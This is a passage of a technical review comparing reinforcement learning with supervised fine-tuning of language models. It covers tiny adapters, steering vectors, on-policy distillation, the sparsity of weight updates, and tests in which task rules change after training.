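| 2 | +5.4 | −0.1 | +5.8 | +1.6 |
| 4 | +8.4 | −1.1 | +7.5 | −0.1 |
| 8 | +9.6 | +0.3 | +9.1 | +3.2 |

The tiny adapters clearly raised the sampled scores but hardly changed the greedy ones. Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token that spoils a solution. If training makes the most likely tokens even more likely, this happens less often and the sampled score rises, though the model may not solve any problem it couldn't already solve with greedy decoding. Most of the gain at these sizes seems to come from this greater reliability.

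Larger adapters raised scores further. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained on the harder MATH problems, an adapter with 256 parameters raised the sampled MATH-500 score by 16.9 points, to about 60%, still below the untrained model's greedy score of 64%. LoRA with 81 million parameters raised the sampled score to 72%, so it must have added something that greedy decoding alone does not provide.

With 16 shared parameters, the sampled score after training on MATH was about 58%, far below the 74.6% that Morris and colleagues report with 13. The two experiments differed in how the matrices shared coefficients, which may explain part of the gap. The gap would be easier to explain if Morris and colleagues in fact started from the Instruct version.

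The rerun also compared GRPO with a search that uses no gradients. A statistical model proposes values for the few trainable numbers, the language model attempts 256 problems with the resulting adapter, and the number of correct answers guides the next proposal. With up to four trainable numbers, this search matched or beat GRPO while using about 30% as much computation. On the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the sampled MATH-500 score by 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points with one, two and four numbers, compared with 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9 for GRPO. Its lead on this model and test was gone at eight numbers, and with 64 or more it tended to do worse than GRPO.

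### Model size and model family

In the Qwen2.5 Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to come within 5% of their best score. Training 16 parameters raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 32.7% to 37.1%, which is 29% of its gain from full training. Training one parameter per matrix, 252 in total, achieved 80% of that gain. Comparing these shares with those of the 7-billion-parameter model is risky because that model's baseline comes from another source. Kulkarni and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. Training four parameters raised the sampled GSM8K score by 8.4 points in the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model and by 2.3 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

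Morris and colleagues suggest that adjusting a handful of numbers may be enough to train models with trillions of parameters for many tasks. This is a long extrapolation from models with a few billion parameters. The trend may arise because larger models already have more of the necessary skills, so training has less to add.

Llama models responded less than Qwen models. With fewer than five trainable parameters they barely improved, and with 500 they reached 85% on GSM8K. With 100 parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60% and the Qwen model of the same size scored 74%. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama to reach the same performance. They mention differences in architecture and pretraining as possible causes, including Qwen's possible exposure to similar problems.

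The rerun found even smaller effects outside the Qwen family. With up to four trained parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 points. These three models had very little to learn from, because they solved only 1% to 3% of their training problems, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the same problems. In 90% to 97% of the three models' groups, all four answers received the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no gradient. Zeng and colleagues had already found that RL from a pretrained model fails when the problems are too hard for it. With problems of suitable difficulty, their full fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K.

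The gradient-free search also found little in these models, even though it does not need differences within a group. But it used the same hard problems. At a 3% success rate, a model gets about eight of 256 answers right, give or take three, so a slightly better adapter is hard to recognise. Testing tiny adapters on Llama with easier problems would show whether the weak response comes from the model or the training data.

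### What 208 bits can hold

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits. The GSM8K run graded 7,500 × 3 × 4 = 90,000 answers, so its rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the adapter can store. In the rank-one experiments by Thinking Machines, the adapter could store all the information the rewards could supply. The TinyLoRA result shows that RL can work with an adapter too small to do that. The maximum information in the rewards limits how much a model can learn from them, but it is a poor guide to how much the model needs to store.

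This is because many rewards carry the same information. For example, finding out which of two biased coins lands heads more often may take thousands of tosses, each supplying up to one bit, but the answer is a single bit. The gradient-free search is an example with real models. It receives one count per batch of 256 answers, which is at most about 8 bits, so a typical run of 480 batches supplies at most about 4,000 bits. GRPO received up to 101,000 bits but did no better when training four or fewer numbers.

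The 208 bits select one of the $2^{208}$ models that the adapter can produce from about 15 gigabytes of frozen weights. Nearly everything the model knows, including the mathematics, is in those weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer.

The small size does rule out one explanation, that the adapter stores the answers to the training problems, since 208 bits amount to less than 0.03 bits per problem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to prove limits on how much worse a trained model can do on new problems. A simple textbook version of such a limit, for an adapter of $b$ bits and $N$ independently drawn training problems, is

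$$\text{training accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is about 0.10, so accuracy on new problems of the same kind should be at most ten percentage points lower than on the training problems. For a rank-one adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the right side is far above 1, so the formula gives no useful limit. The limit applies only if the frozen model had not already seen the training problems.

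Morris and colleagues conclude that RL makes "fundamentally more information-dense updates than SFT". The most sensible reading is that each stored bit raises the test score more under RL. With 208 bits each, RL gained 15 points and SFT gained seven. The phrase can't mean that RL provides more information per answer, because they argue that it provides less, or that the RL adapter holds more bits, because both adapters are the same size.

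### Does the reward separate signal from noise?

Morris and colleagues propose that the difference arises because the reward separates useful features of an answer from irrelevant ones. Suppose a model writes out its steps in half of its answers and, independently, opens with a greeting in half. It is right 80% of the time with steps and 60% without, so the average reward is 0.7. Answers with steps then have an average advantage of 0.1 and answers without them −0.1, while the greeting doesn't change the average advantage.

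If we add the advantages of answers with steps and subtract those of answers without them, the expected total after 100 answers is 10 in favour of steps, with a random variation of about 4.5. After 10,000 answers, it is 1,000, with a variation of 45. The corresponding total for the greeting stays around zero, with a similar variation. The expected total for steps grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

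SFT on written solutions has no such filter, so according to the hypothesis a small adapter runs out of capacity because it has to store the solutions' layout as well as their reasoning. Another possibility is that the adapter has enough capacity, but SFT trains it to imitate the solutions' wording. The SFT loss falls whenever the model predicts that wording better, so using the 13 parameters for imitation may lower the loss most, even if it does little for accuracy.

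The experiment cannot properly test the hypothesis, because the RL and SFT runs differed in the source of the answers as well as in the reward. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own output might behave differently, but their theoretical argument assumes, for simplicity, that SFT uses correct answers from the model itself.

Under that assumption, SFT can also separate signal from noise. In the example, 57% of the correct answers include steps ($0.8/1.4$), compared with 50% of all answers, while half of the correct answers still open with a greeting. SFT on the correct answers would therefore make steps more common without changing how often the model opens with a greeting. The reward has already been used to remove the wrong answers, and the rest come from the model itself, so their irrelevant features are already as common as in its usual output. A useful next experiment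 would be to train the same 13 numbers with SFT on the model's own correct answers. A score near 91% would show that RL's advantage does not depend on using a reward for every answer during training.

Some evidence suggests that a detailed training signal does not always need a large adapter. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters to match the token probabilities of models that had already gone through RL. With only 100 problems, the adapters reached the RL models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 in all four pairs tested. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the models, but that is still far more than TinyLoRA.

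### Training only steering vectors

Another way to restrict RL is to leave every weight alone and train only a steering vector for each layer. This is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to the layer's output at every token:

$$h_\ell \;\to\; h_\ell + s_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and $s_\ell$ is the steering vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer output, this makes about 131,000 trainable numbers. That is far more than 13, but the intervention is very simple because the vector is the same for every input. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, compared it with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning. These are the results of training and testing on GSM8K:

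| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The gains of the first and third models look larger than they are. The grading program accepted an answer only if the model had put it in a LaTeX box, which an untrained model often fails to do. Using their own prompts and greedy decoding, Zeng and colleagues measured 55.7% for the same untrained Qwen model and 39.7% for the same Llama model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from formatting the answer correctly.

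Steering vectors trained and tested on MATH beat full fine-tuning by 6.9 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B but trailed it by 1.6 to 5.3 points in the other models. LoRA beat full fine-tuning by even more in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that the settings for full fine-tuning were poor there. Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of settings. They interpret their results as evidence that the skills were already in the pretrained models, but this interpretation depends on their assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features.

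To find out what the vectors do, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time in a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only change how likely each token is. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

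Choosing one token from Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 takes only 17 bits, so a ten-point gain from 208 bits is less surprising than it seems. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. Earlier-layer vectors often did better than last-layer ones, so a better first word is only part of what RL teaches.

The vectors can also improve related models. Those trained on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B gave the Instruct version 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

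### Beyond mathematics

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn that the results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot-control model, using adapters of up to a few hundred parameters to change how high the robot holds an object while carrying it. This also changes the style in which the model performs a task it can already do.

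*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained only steering vectors with RL in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The gains exceeded those of two RL-tuned versions of the model, one rewarded for legible text in its images and the other for a predicted human preference score. A separate test measured how well steering vectors and LoRA adapters of the same size could reproduce what earlier training had achieved. LoRA did detectably better when that training was SFT, but not when it was RL. The SFT was DreamBooth, which teaches a model to draw a particular subject from a few photographs, so the task differed as well as the training method.

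## On-policy distillation as a test of the two explanations

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) learns from its own answers, as in RL, but a second model (the teacher) scores every token. This separates the source of the text from the density of the training signal, which the TinyLoRA runs could not do.

### How the method works

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version:

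1. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token. It writes nothing itself.
3. Each token gets its own advantage, which is positive if the teacher finds the token likelier than the student does and negative if it finds it less likely.
4. The student takes an ordinary RL step with these advantages, then writes new answers.

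For the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the advantage is $\log 0.1$, about −2.3. A token with 50% from the student and 90% from the teacher has an advantage of about 0.6. Averaged over the student's possible next tokens, the advantage is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Training therefore reduces

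$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each token's update ignores its effect on later tokens.

In one example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model gave low scores to the tokens that began this mistaken reasoning, but did not penalise the wrong final answer because it was predictable from the text before it. An outcome reward would have given every token the same negative advantage.

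### Four combinations

| | One score per answer | A signal for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own text | RL with an outcome reward; SFT on the model's own correct answers | On-policy distillation |
| Text from another source | Outcome rewards for another model's answers | SFT on supplied answers |

SFT on the model's own correct answers has a loss term for every token, but the model wrote those tokens, so the only new information is which answers were right. The sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found after this kind of training therefore fit both explanations.

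On-policy distillation is a more informative test. It should resemble SFT in its weight updates and the adapter rank it needs if the sparse reward explains RL's behaviour, and should resemble RL in both if the source of the training text explains that behaviour.

### Between SFT and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, first ran SFT on the pretrained Qwen3 8B model. They then trained the resulting checkpoint in two separate runs, one with RL and one with distillation from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same mathematics problems for both. They measured each method's changes from its own starting point, using Zhu and colleagues' stricter tolerance.

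| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of the strongest directions in one layer | Over 10° | About 1° | Under 0.5° |
| Relative change in singular values | About 0.001 | About 0.0001 | About 0.00001 |
| Changed weights that were among the smallest 30% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

Distillation falls between RL and supervised fine-tuning on every measure, and is closer to RL on sparsity and rotation. Its sparsity stayed between 48.6% and 57.1% when Shen and colleagues varied the student's size, the teacher and the subject. For a 4-billion-parameter student, teachers with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same sparsity.

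The last row partly reflects how many weights changed overall. Together, the averages imply that RL changed about 68% of the smallest weights and 11% of the rest, while distillation changed about 83% and 31%. Rounding would produce this pattern because it hides more of the changes to large weights.

Shen and colleagues explain distillation's middle position by extending the three-gate theory. RL multiplies the gradients of all the tokens in an answer by one number, whereas distillation uses a separate number for each token. They argue that this allows updates in more directions and makes them larger, so more weights cross the rounding threshold. On this view both explanations are partly right, because training on the student's own text keeps the update sparse, while the per-token signal makes it less sparse.

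The comparison with SFT is weak evidence for the first half of that claim. SFT started from a pretrained model, used a learning rate ten times as high and ran for 5,375 steps, compared with 299 for distillation. RL and distillation are easier to compare because they shared a starting point and a learning rate. RL ran for longer, at 1,023 steps, so training length does not explain why distillation changed more weights.

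### Few directions despite a dense signal

Shen and colleagues also followed the stable rank of the updates:

$$\text{stable rank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is near 1 if one direction dominates and equals the full rank if all directions are equally strong. The stable rank rose during SFT and fell during RL. During distillation it stayed in a narrow, low range and ended near RL's level, even though distillation's total update was considerably larger.

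To test whether a few directions were enough, Shen and colleagues paused training about 20% of the way through and found the 16 strongest input directions of each matrix's update so far. They then continued training only along those directions. Distillation scored about the same on mathematics problems as it had without this restriction, while SFT did worse. So training with a signal for every token does not necessarily require many directions. But SFT had to turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model, which is probably a larger change than distillation had to make.

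Three further experiments changed one ingredient of distillation at a time:

- Scoring only 25% or 50% of the tokens hardly affected the stable rank.
- Training on answers written by the teacher hardly affected it either, though the total update grew somewhat.
- Replacing most of the teacher's signal with an outcome reward did change it.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the low stable rank comes from the training objective, not from the source of the text or the number of tokens scored. This counts against the view that on-policy text is essential. But for these runs they report stable rank, not the share of unchanged weights, and they measured only attention matrices. Also, scoring a quarter of the tokens in a long answer still gives hundreds of scores, far more than an outcome reward gives.

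### The same teacher, with and without the student's own text

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation and SFT more closely. The student was the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the teachers were DeepScaleR and JustRL, two mathematics models that other developers had trained from it with RL. In SFT the student copied the teacher's answers, and in distillation it wrote its own answers to the same problems. The table gives the share of weights unchanged from the student's starting point.

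| Teacher | RL (the teacher itself) | On-policy distillation | SFT on the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 77.9% | 83.0% | 26.6% |
| JustRL | 34.7% | 69.8% | 29.0% |

Distillation changed even fewer weights than the RL runs that produced the teachers, and many of them were the same weights. Of those that changed in distillation from DeepScaleR, 67.5% had also changed in DeepScaleR's own training, compared with 22.1% expected by chance. A sparse reward is evidently not necessary for a sparse update. It isn't sufficient either, since RL changed about two thirds of the model's weights in the JustRL row.

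Learning rate again confounds the comparison, because it was 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for distillation. SFT also trained for longer, although it had already changed 57% of the weights at the first checkpoint reported for the JustRL teacher. DeepScaleR gives another reason to suspect the learning rate. It is a lightly modified version of the student, so its answers should have been fairly familiar to the student. If familiar text were enough to make updates sparse, as Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture, SFT on those answers should have left most weights unchanged. It didn't, so either the text has to come from the student itself or the higher learning rate outweighed the effect of familiarity.

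These measurements also cast doubt on the idea that the old tolerance of 0.00001 hid changes in about a quarter of DeepScaleR's weights. Yu and colleagues rounded both models to bf16 and counted only identical values as unchanged, yet still found 77.4% of the weights unchanged, compared with Zhu and colleagues' 53.8%. DeepScaleR's developers published it in 32 bits, so Zhu and colleagues may have found more changes because they compared the weights without rounding them.

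Yu and colleagues then kept only the strongest 1% of the directions in each matrix's update and scaled the result up to the update's original size. With DeepScaleR as the teacher, the distilled model's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 39.4% to 41.5%. The SFT model's score fell from 38.3% to 1.7%, far below the student's 29.2% before training. Part of this collapse may come from the scaling. The SFT update was already 17 times as large as the distillation update, and its strongest 16 directions held a smaller share of it, so scaling enlarged them by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 1.9 for distillation.

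### A common limit on the gradient

A theory by Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, covers all of these methods. For each weight $i$, they define

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\partial_i \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x))^2\big]$$

This measures how strongly the weight affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. They write the average gradient of each method as $g_i = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[a(y)\,\partial_i \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, where only the signal $a$ depends on the method. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

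$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[a(y)^2]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

For RL, $a$ is the reward minus its mean. For SFT, $a$ is the answer's probability in the training data divided by its probability under the model, minus 1. In the toy problem with five answers, the model is right 28% of the time, so for RL the first factor is $\sqrt{0.28 \times 0.72}$, about 0.45. For SFT on the textbook answer, which the model gives 4% of the time, the first factor is $\sqrt{1/0.04 - 1}$, about 4.9. For SFT on answer A, which the model gives 24% of the time, it is about 1.8.

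The second factor, $\sqrt{F_i}$, is the same for every method applied to a given model, so it cannot explain why SFT changes more weights than RL. Any difference in the limit on the gradient must come from the first factor, which for SFT grows as the text becomes less familiar. This favours the source of the text as the explanation. But the inequality limits only the gradient, and AdamW can turn small gradients into steps of normal size.

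The theory does help predict where learning takes place. Zhang and colleagues calculated $F_i$ for every weight of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before RL on mathematics. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest values achieved 85% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Training equally many randomly chosen weights did much worse.

### Faster learning from the same kind of text

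The density of the signal has a clearer effect on speed. Thinking Machines Lab trained the pretrained Qwen3 8B on DeepMath with RL and a rank-128 adapter, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the pretrained model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, while RL had needed 70. Because distillation also used shorter answers and smaller batches, it needed an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation.

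Distillation even worked with a single problem. After 20 steps with 256 answers each, the student approximately matched the teacher's AIME score.

Since both methods trained on the student's own text, the speed-up supports the argument that an outcome reward carries little information. But the speed-up is modest compared with the number of scores, which can run to thousands per answer, so many of the scores must be redundant. The comparison also leaves out the work of finding a good way to solve the problems, which RL had to discover and distillation only had to copy.

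The experiment is weak evidence about capacity. The teacher was the pretrained model plus a rank-128 adapter, so a student with an adapter of the same rank could match it exactly. In a more relevant run, a rank-32 adapter scored 13% below full fine-tuning on AIME after SFT on 400,000 problems. After on-policy distillation from a separate Qwen3 teacher, the gap was 6%. If a dense signal always needed a large adapter, distillation should not have narrowed the gap. The remaining 6% could be left over from SFT, since distillation started from the SFT models.

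### Does a denser reward need a higher rank?

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a student project from a Stanford course, tested this question directly. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH with GRPO and three kinds of reward: one per answer, one per reasoning step and one per token. The token rewards came from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. Each entry below is the average accuracy of three runs on 100 test problems. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

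| Rank | Outcome reward | Reward per step (peak) | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Rank one did about as well as full fine-tuning with every reward, and no column shows a steady rise with rank. For the step rewards, the table reports peak scores because those runs later collapsed to zero. The model could earn more reward by writing more steps, so its answers grew until they hit the length limit without giving a result.

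Gernitis's conclusion that the experiment falsifies the link between information and rank is too strong. With 100 test problems, the chance error in a single score is about five points. Full fine-tuning gained only 4.5 points from the token rewards, so a small adapter could have missed the whole gain and the difference would still be within that error.

The runs were also too short to supply much more information than a rank-one adapter could hold. Each had 100 steps with 16 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, which gives at most about 2.5 million bits at one bit per token. A rank-one adapter on this model has about 1.1 million parameters and could hold around 2.2 million bits, at an estimated two bits per parameter. Even the theory under test would therefore predict little or no disadvantage for rank one.

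The project is a careful pilot study, with three seeds per setting and the same test problems throughout, but it is unreviewed work by one student on one small model. It is reasonable evidence that rank one can be enough for short distillation runs, but it does not cover longer runs. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that combines reward and distillation. The method's average reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 for ranks 8 to 128, but the comparison did not include rank one.

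### The missing combination

None of these experiments gave outcome rewards to answers from another source. The closest case is DPO on unfamiliar pairs of answers, where each pair supplies only one preference. This training apparently changed most of Zephyr's weights. That would favour the source of the text as the explanation, but the starting checkpoint is unclear. There is no comparable measurement of the rank needed.

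A direct test would take right and wrong answers from another model and train the student on them with one score per answer. This is hard to do because, to estimate the usual RL gradient from such text, each answer has to be weighted by the student's probability of writing it divided by the other model's. That ratio is close to zero for answers unfamiliar to the student, so it would learn almost nothing from them. Without the weighting, the student would learn from these answers, but its updates would no longer follow the standard RL gradient.

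The opposite corner of the table, a dense signal on another model's text, also needs a better test. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, small adapters learned from a dense signal on answers written by the teacher. However, each teacher was an RL-trained version of the student's base model, so its text was probably familiar to the student. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated teacher, at the same learning rate as on-policy distillation, would show whether SFT changes so many weights and needs such large adapters because the text is unfamiliar.

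## Tests in which the rules change after training

The source of a model's training answers may also affect how well it performs on tasks that differ from those it was trained on. The best-known evidence comes from Chu and colleagues, who trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In every test they report, RL improved the model's accuracy under the new conditions and SFT reduced it.

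### A card game and a navigation task

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, with SFT. They then continued from the same checkpoint with either RL, using PPO, or more SFT.

One task, GeneralPoints, is the card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. For a hand of ace, 3, king and 6, the two versions are:

- **Training:** the prompt states that jack, queen and king all count as 10. One solution is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1.
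- **Test:** the prompt states that they count as 11, 12 and 13. One solution is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

A program checks each equation and reports mistakes, and the model gets up to five attempts.

The other task, V-IRL, uses routes through real streets. The model receives written directions such as "turn right to face north" and chooses one move at a time. In training, it must give each turn as a compass direction, which is "north" in this example. In the test, it can only choose left, right, slightly left or slightly right for a turn, so the correct answer is "right".

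Both tasks have a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues also ran tests in which the rules stayed the same but the images changed. For one task, they trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and for the other, they trained it on images of New York and tested it on images of cities around the world.

| What changed after training | Input | Before | After RL | After SFT |
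|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | Text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values | Images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Names of directions | Text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Names of directions | Images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | Images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | Images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Chu and colleagues show results on the original training rules only as curves. They single out one anomaly, the image version of the card game, in which SFT never exceeded about 30% even on the training rule, at any learning rate they tried. RL made the model better at recognising the cards in the image, while SFT made it worse.

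The text version of the navigation task gives the strongest evidence for RL. The written directions name both the side and the compass direction, so under the new rule the model mostly has to pick a different word from the same sentence. The model that scored 1.3% probably kept giving compass directions rather than losing the ability to follow a route. In one failure that Chu and colleagues print, the model answers "northwest", which is no longer a permitted move. Errors like this are rule memorisation, although the paper defines memorisation as near-exact copying of training examples.

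Some of the other results are weaker. In the card game, RL gained only about three points under the new values, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from SFT making the model worse. The navigation figures for new direction names count single moves. In the image version, the model completed no more than 1% of whole routes after either kind of training. The city test has only 18 routes, and its percentages correspond to 3 routes before training, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT, so SFT's loss is a single route.

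RL's gain in the card game also depended on repeated attempts. RL raised accuracy under the new values by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round. The SFT data in the main experiments contained no failed attempts or corrections, so only RL gave the model practice in using feedback from the checks.

### Why RL needed SFT first

When Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed. The original model wrote long, unstructured answers, and in one example it began a Python program to search for a solution instead of giving an equation. The checker could not find an answer to reward, so RL had nothing to reinforce. A round of SFT taught the model the required format.

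Their results therefore show how RL after SFT compares with further SFT, but not what RL does alone. Other models may not need SFT before RL, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers have found that SFT helps later RL mainly when the starting model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong.

A model can also receive too much SFT before RL. In the image version of the navigation task, Chu and colleagues started RL from a heavily trained SFT checkpoint that chose fewer than 1% of moves correctly under the new rule, and RL did not restore its accuracy.

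### One rule, two interpretations

The SFT examples paired each prompt with one expert answer, and all followed the same rule. A model trained on this data can learn either to count a king as 10 or to count it as whatever the prompt states. Both methods give identical answers during training, so the SFT loss is the same for both.

RL also trained under one rule, so its reward could not distinguish them either. The lack of variety in the prompts therefore cannot by itself explain the methods' different results. RL seems to have preserved the model's existing tendency to read the rule, while SFT on expert answers weakened it.

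Chu and colleagues tried SFT on data that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than its data. That conclusion is too broad, because the added data still followed the same single rule.

The test prompts may also be flawed. In two printed examples, the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 near the top, but still count as 10 in the answer template further down. If the real prompts contained the same contradiction, it could have lowered both methods' scores, and would have most affected a model accustomed to the old rule.

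### Equal computation, unequal training

Chu and colleagues matched the two methods by estimated computation. For a model with $N$ parameters, their estimates for the training after the shared checkpoint are

$$C_{\text{SFT}} = 6N D_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad C_{\text{RL}} = 6N D_{\text{RL}} + 2N\lambda D_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on, and $\lambda$ accounts for the extra text it processes when generating answers for RL. They estimate $\lambda$ at 6 for the card game, so the computation per training token is $18N$ for RL and $6N$ for SFT. SFT can then train on three times as many tokens with the same computation. This is a fair way to compare what each method achieves with equal computation, but it gives SFT more opportunity to overspecialise.

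Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the text card game experiment and tested the models throughout training. Accuracy under the new card values peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for the Llama model and 120 of 800 for a Qwen2.5 model. It then declined while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Later RL recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not enough to reach the SFT peak.

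This shows that Chu and colleagues measured SFT well after its best point. Finding that point required tests under the new rule, because the loss under the training rule did not indicate where it was. Developers who do not know how the rules will change therefore cannot choose a checkpoint this way. RL partly avoids that choice, although in the Llama model it restored accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200.

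Jin and colleagues also found that the singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed in either stage. The loss and recovery of accuracy instead correlated with rotations of the singular vectors. Zhu and colleagues had likewise measured more rotation after SFT than after RL. Such correlations do not show that rotation causes the failures.

### When longer training helps

More SFT can improve a model's performance on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3 14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning from a larger Qwen3 model. They then tested it on other subjects, rather than on new rules. After one pass over the data, the model had improved in mathematics but gained little elsewhere, and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, its coding score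 had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its science score from 44.1% to 63.3%.

Short answers and long reasoning may therefore need different amounts of training. In the card game, the answer is little more than an equation, and the model soon learns to produce it without using the rule. Long reasoning is harder to imitate. Early in training, Ren and colleagues' models wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths, and their scores recovered as the answers became shorter.

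A second dataset from the same experiments used a game similar to the card game. It contained 20,000 examples of Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the examples again included long written reasoning. SFT on this game alone raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 77.8% to 91.5% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Even SFT on a narrow arithmetic game can evidently teach skills that transfer, but the effect depends on the model. The same data raised InternLM2.5 20B's MATH500 score by less than one point.

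Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five tests, which covered mathematics, coding, science and knowledge. However, SFT had the advantage of using answers from a stronger model, while the model trained with GRPO had to find solutions itself. The comparison also did not control for computation, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is better in general.

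### Several rules and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested more directly whether SFT models fail because they ignore the rule in the prompt. They stated a new rule in the prompt but graded the answers by the old one. A Llama model trained with SFT on answers alone scored 68% by the old rule, almost the same as its 71% in training, and zero by the new one. This model had memorised the old rule. The Qwen model failed differently, scoring only 1% by the old rule.

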